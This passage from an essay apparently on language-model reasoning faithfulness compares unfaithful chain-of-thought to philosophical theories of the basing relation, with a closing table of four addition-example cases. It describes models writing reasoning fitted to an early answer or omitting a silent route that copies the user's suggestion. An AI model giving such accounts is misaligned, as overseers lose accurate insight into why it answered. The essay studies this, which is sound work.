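Philosophers have a similar problem with human beliefs. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* illustrates the difference between having a good reason and believing for that reason with the example of a juror. The juror has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty, but believes it because a coin came up heads. The basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it.

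Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes an account on which a belief rests on a reason, roughly, if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. Suppose a juror has two independent pieces of evidence, either of which would be convincing alone. The juror would keep the belief after losing either one, so unless a drop in confidence counts as revision, the account implies that the belief rests on neither. Deleting a model's redundant reasoning leads to the same mistake, because the answer stays the same and the reasoning looks unused even if the model used it. Turri argues that reasons must make a difference to what people believe, but admits to having no clear intuitions about cases where more than one reason would be enough.

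The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives a more definite answer. If a person has two reasons and each is sufficient to cause a belief, the belief rests on both, provided that they cause it in the normal way. The entry compares such a belief to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the four or the one would keep the table up. The student's confidence could likewise rest on both recognition and derivation.

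Marshall Swain went further and also counted some reasons that cause nothing. He wanted to explain a case devised by Keith Lehrer, in which a superstitious lawyer believes a client is innocent of a murder because the cards indicate it. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence. The lawyer accepts the argument, but only faith in the cards has the emotional force to sustain the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Swain called the argument a pseudo-overdeterminant, meaning that it doesn't cause the belief but would have caused it if the cards had played no part and the lawyer had still held the belief.

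A pseudo-overdeterminant is much like an unused backup, and Turri objects to it with a baseball example. Curt Schilling pitches and his team wins 2–0. Pedro Martinez stays in the clubhouse, but he would have pitched and won if Schilling hadn't pitched. Martinez made no difference to the win. By the same reasoning, a derivation that the model would have used only if its silent route had failed doesn't explain the answer it gave.

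Joseph Tolliver raised another objection to Swain's theory, which also applies to text written to fit an early answer. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, so the belief about the period rests on the belief about the length. But the student also knows how to infer length from period, so if the measurement had played no part, the belief about the period could have supported the belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to make each belief a basis for the other. A theory of faithfulness with the same flaw would count partial sums as faithful even if the model had worked them out backwards from 647, because such sums could have led to 647 if the model had not started with it.

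Kevin McCain's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, avoids both problems. It requires that the reasons be actual, direct causes of the belief, and that the belief survive if all its other direct causes are removed while these reasons stay fixed. The unused backup and the inferred period fail because they aren't actual causes. A reason in an overdetermined case passes because it did help cause the belief and would have been enough without the other causes. A language model's written reasoning would pass if the model scored well with the text alone and evidence from an unaltered run showed that the text contributed to the answer. Reasoning that was real but not needed would therefore count as a basis for the answer.

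The comparison is limited because philosophers ask which reasons a belief rests on, while the two routes in a language model may use the same reasons. If both start from 204 and 443, the answer rests on those numbers whichever route produces it. A theory of basing wouldn't distinguish redundant text from idle text in that case, but it would if the silent route copied the user's suggestion. In an extreme version of this second case, Jonathan Schaffer's "debasing demon" leaves a person's beliefs true and their reasons good, but makes the beliefs rest on bad reasons instead.

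Basing is also a fact about a believer, whereas faithfulness is a property of a report. A juror who believes something for two reasons and mentions only one has reported a real basis but left another out. The philosophical debate therefore supports the accuracy standard over the dependence standard, but it can't settle how much a report has to disclose. Some theories of basing also require that people consider their reasons good, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a language model does anything similar.

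### Four cases compared

Reasoning that was real but not needed should count as faithful to the derivation it describes. It fails the dependence standard only because the model had another way to reach the answer, which has nothing to do with the text. But such reasoning doesn't fully explain why the model gave that answer, because it leaves out the silent route. This omission matters most when the silent route relies on a different reason, such as the user's suggestion.

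The table applies the standards to four versions of the addition example. In all of them, the model writes correct partial sums, outputs 647 and doesn't mention an early answer.

- *Independent derivation.* The model adds the numbers silently and also derives 647 from its partial sums. Both routes are at work and each is enough.
- *Text written to fit an early answer.* The model starts with a guess of 647, chooses partial sums that arrive there, and copies the total from its text.
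- *Idle text.* The model adds the numbers silently by a different method, and the partial sums contribute nothing.
- *True text with a different silent reason.* The partial sums lead to 647, and so does a silent route that copies the user's remark "I got 647". Each is enough.

The verdicts on dependence apply to cases where someone deletes or corrupts the partial sums without arguing for another answer. The verdicts on usefulness are separate for checking the answer and for predicting how the model would respond to a changed prompt.

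| Case | Dependence | Accuracy | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent derivation | Fails | Passes | Fails | Good for checking and predicting |
| Text written to fit an early answer | Passes | Fails | Fails | Good for checking only |
| Idle text | Fails | Fails | Fails | Good for checking and predicting |
| True text with a different silent reason | Fails | Passes | Fails | Good for checking only |
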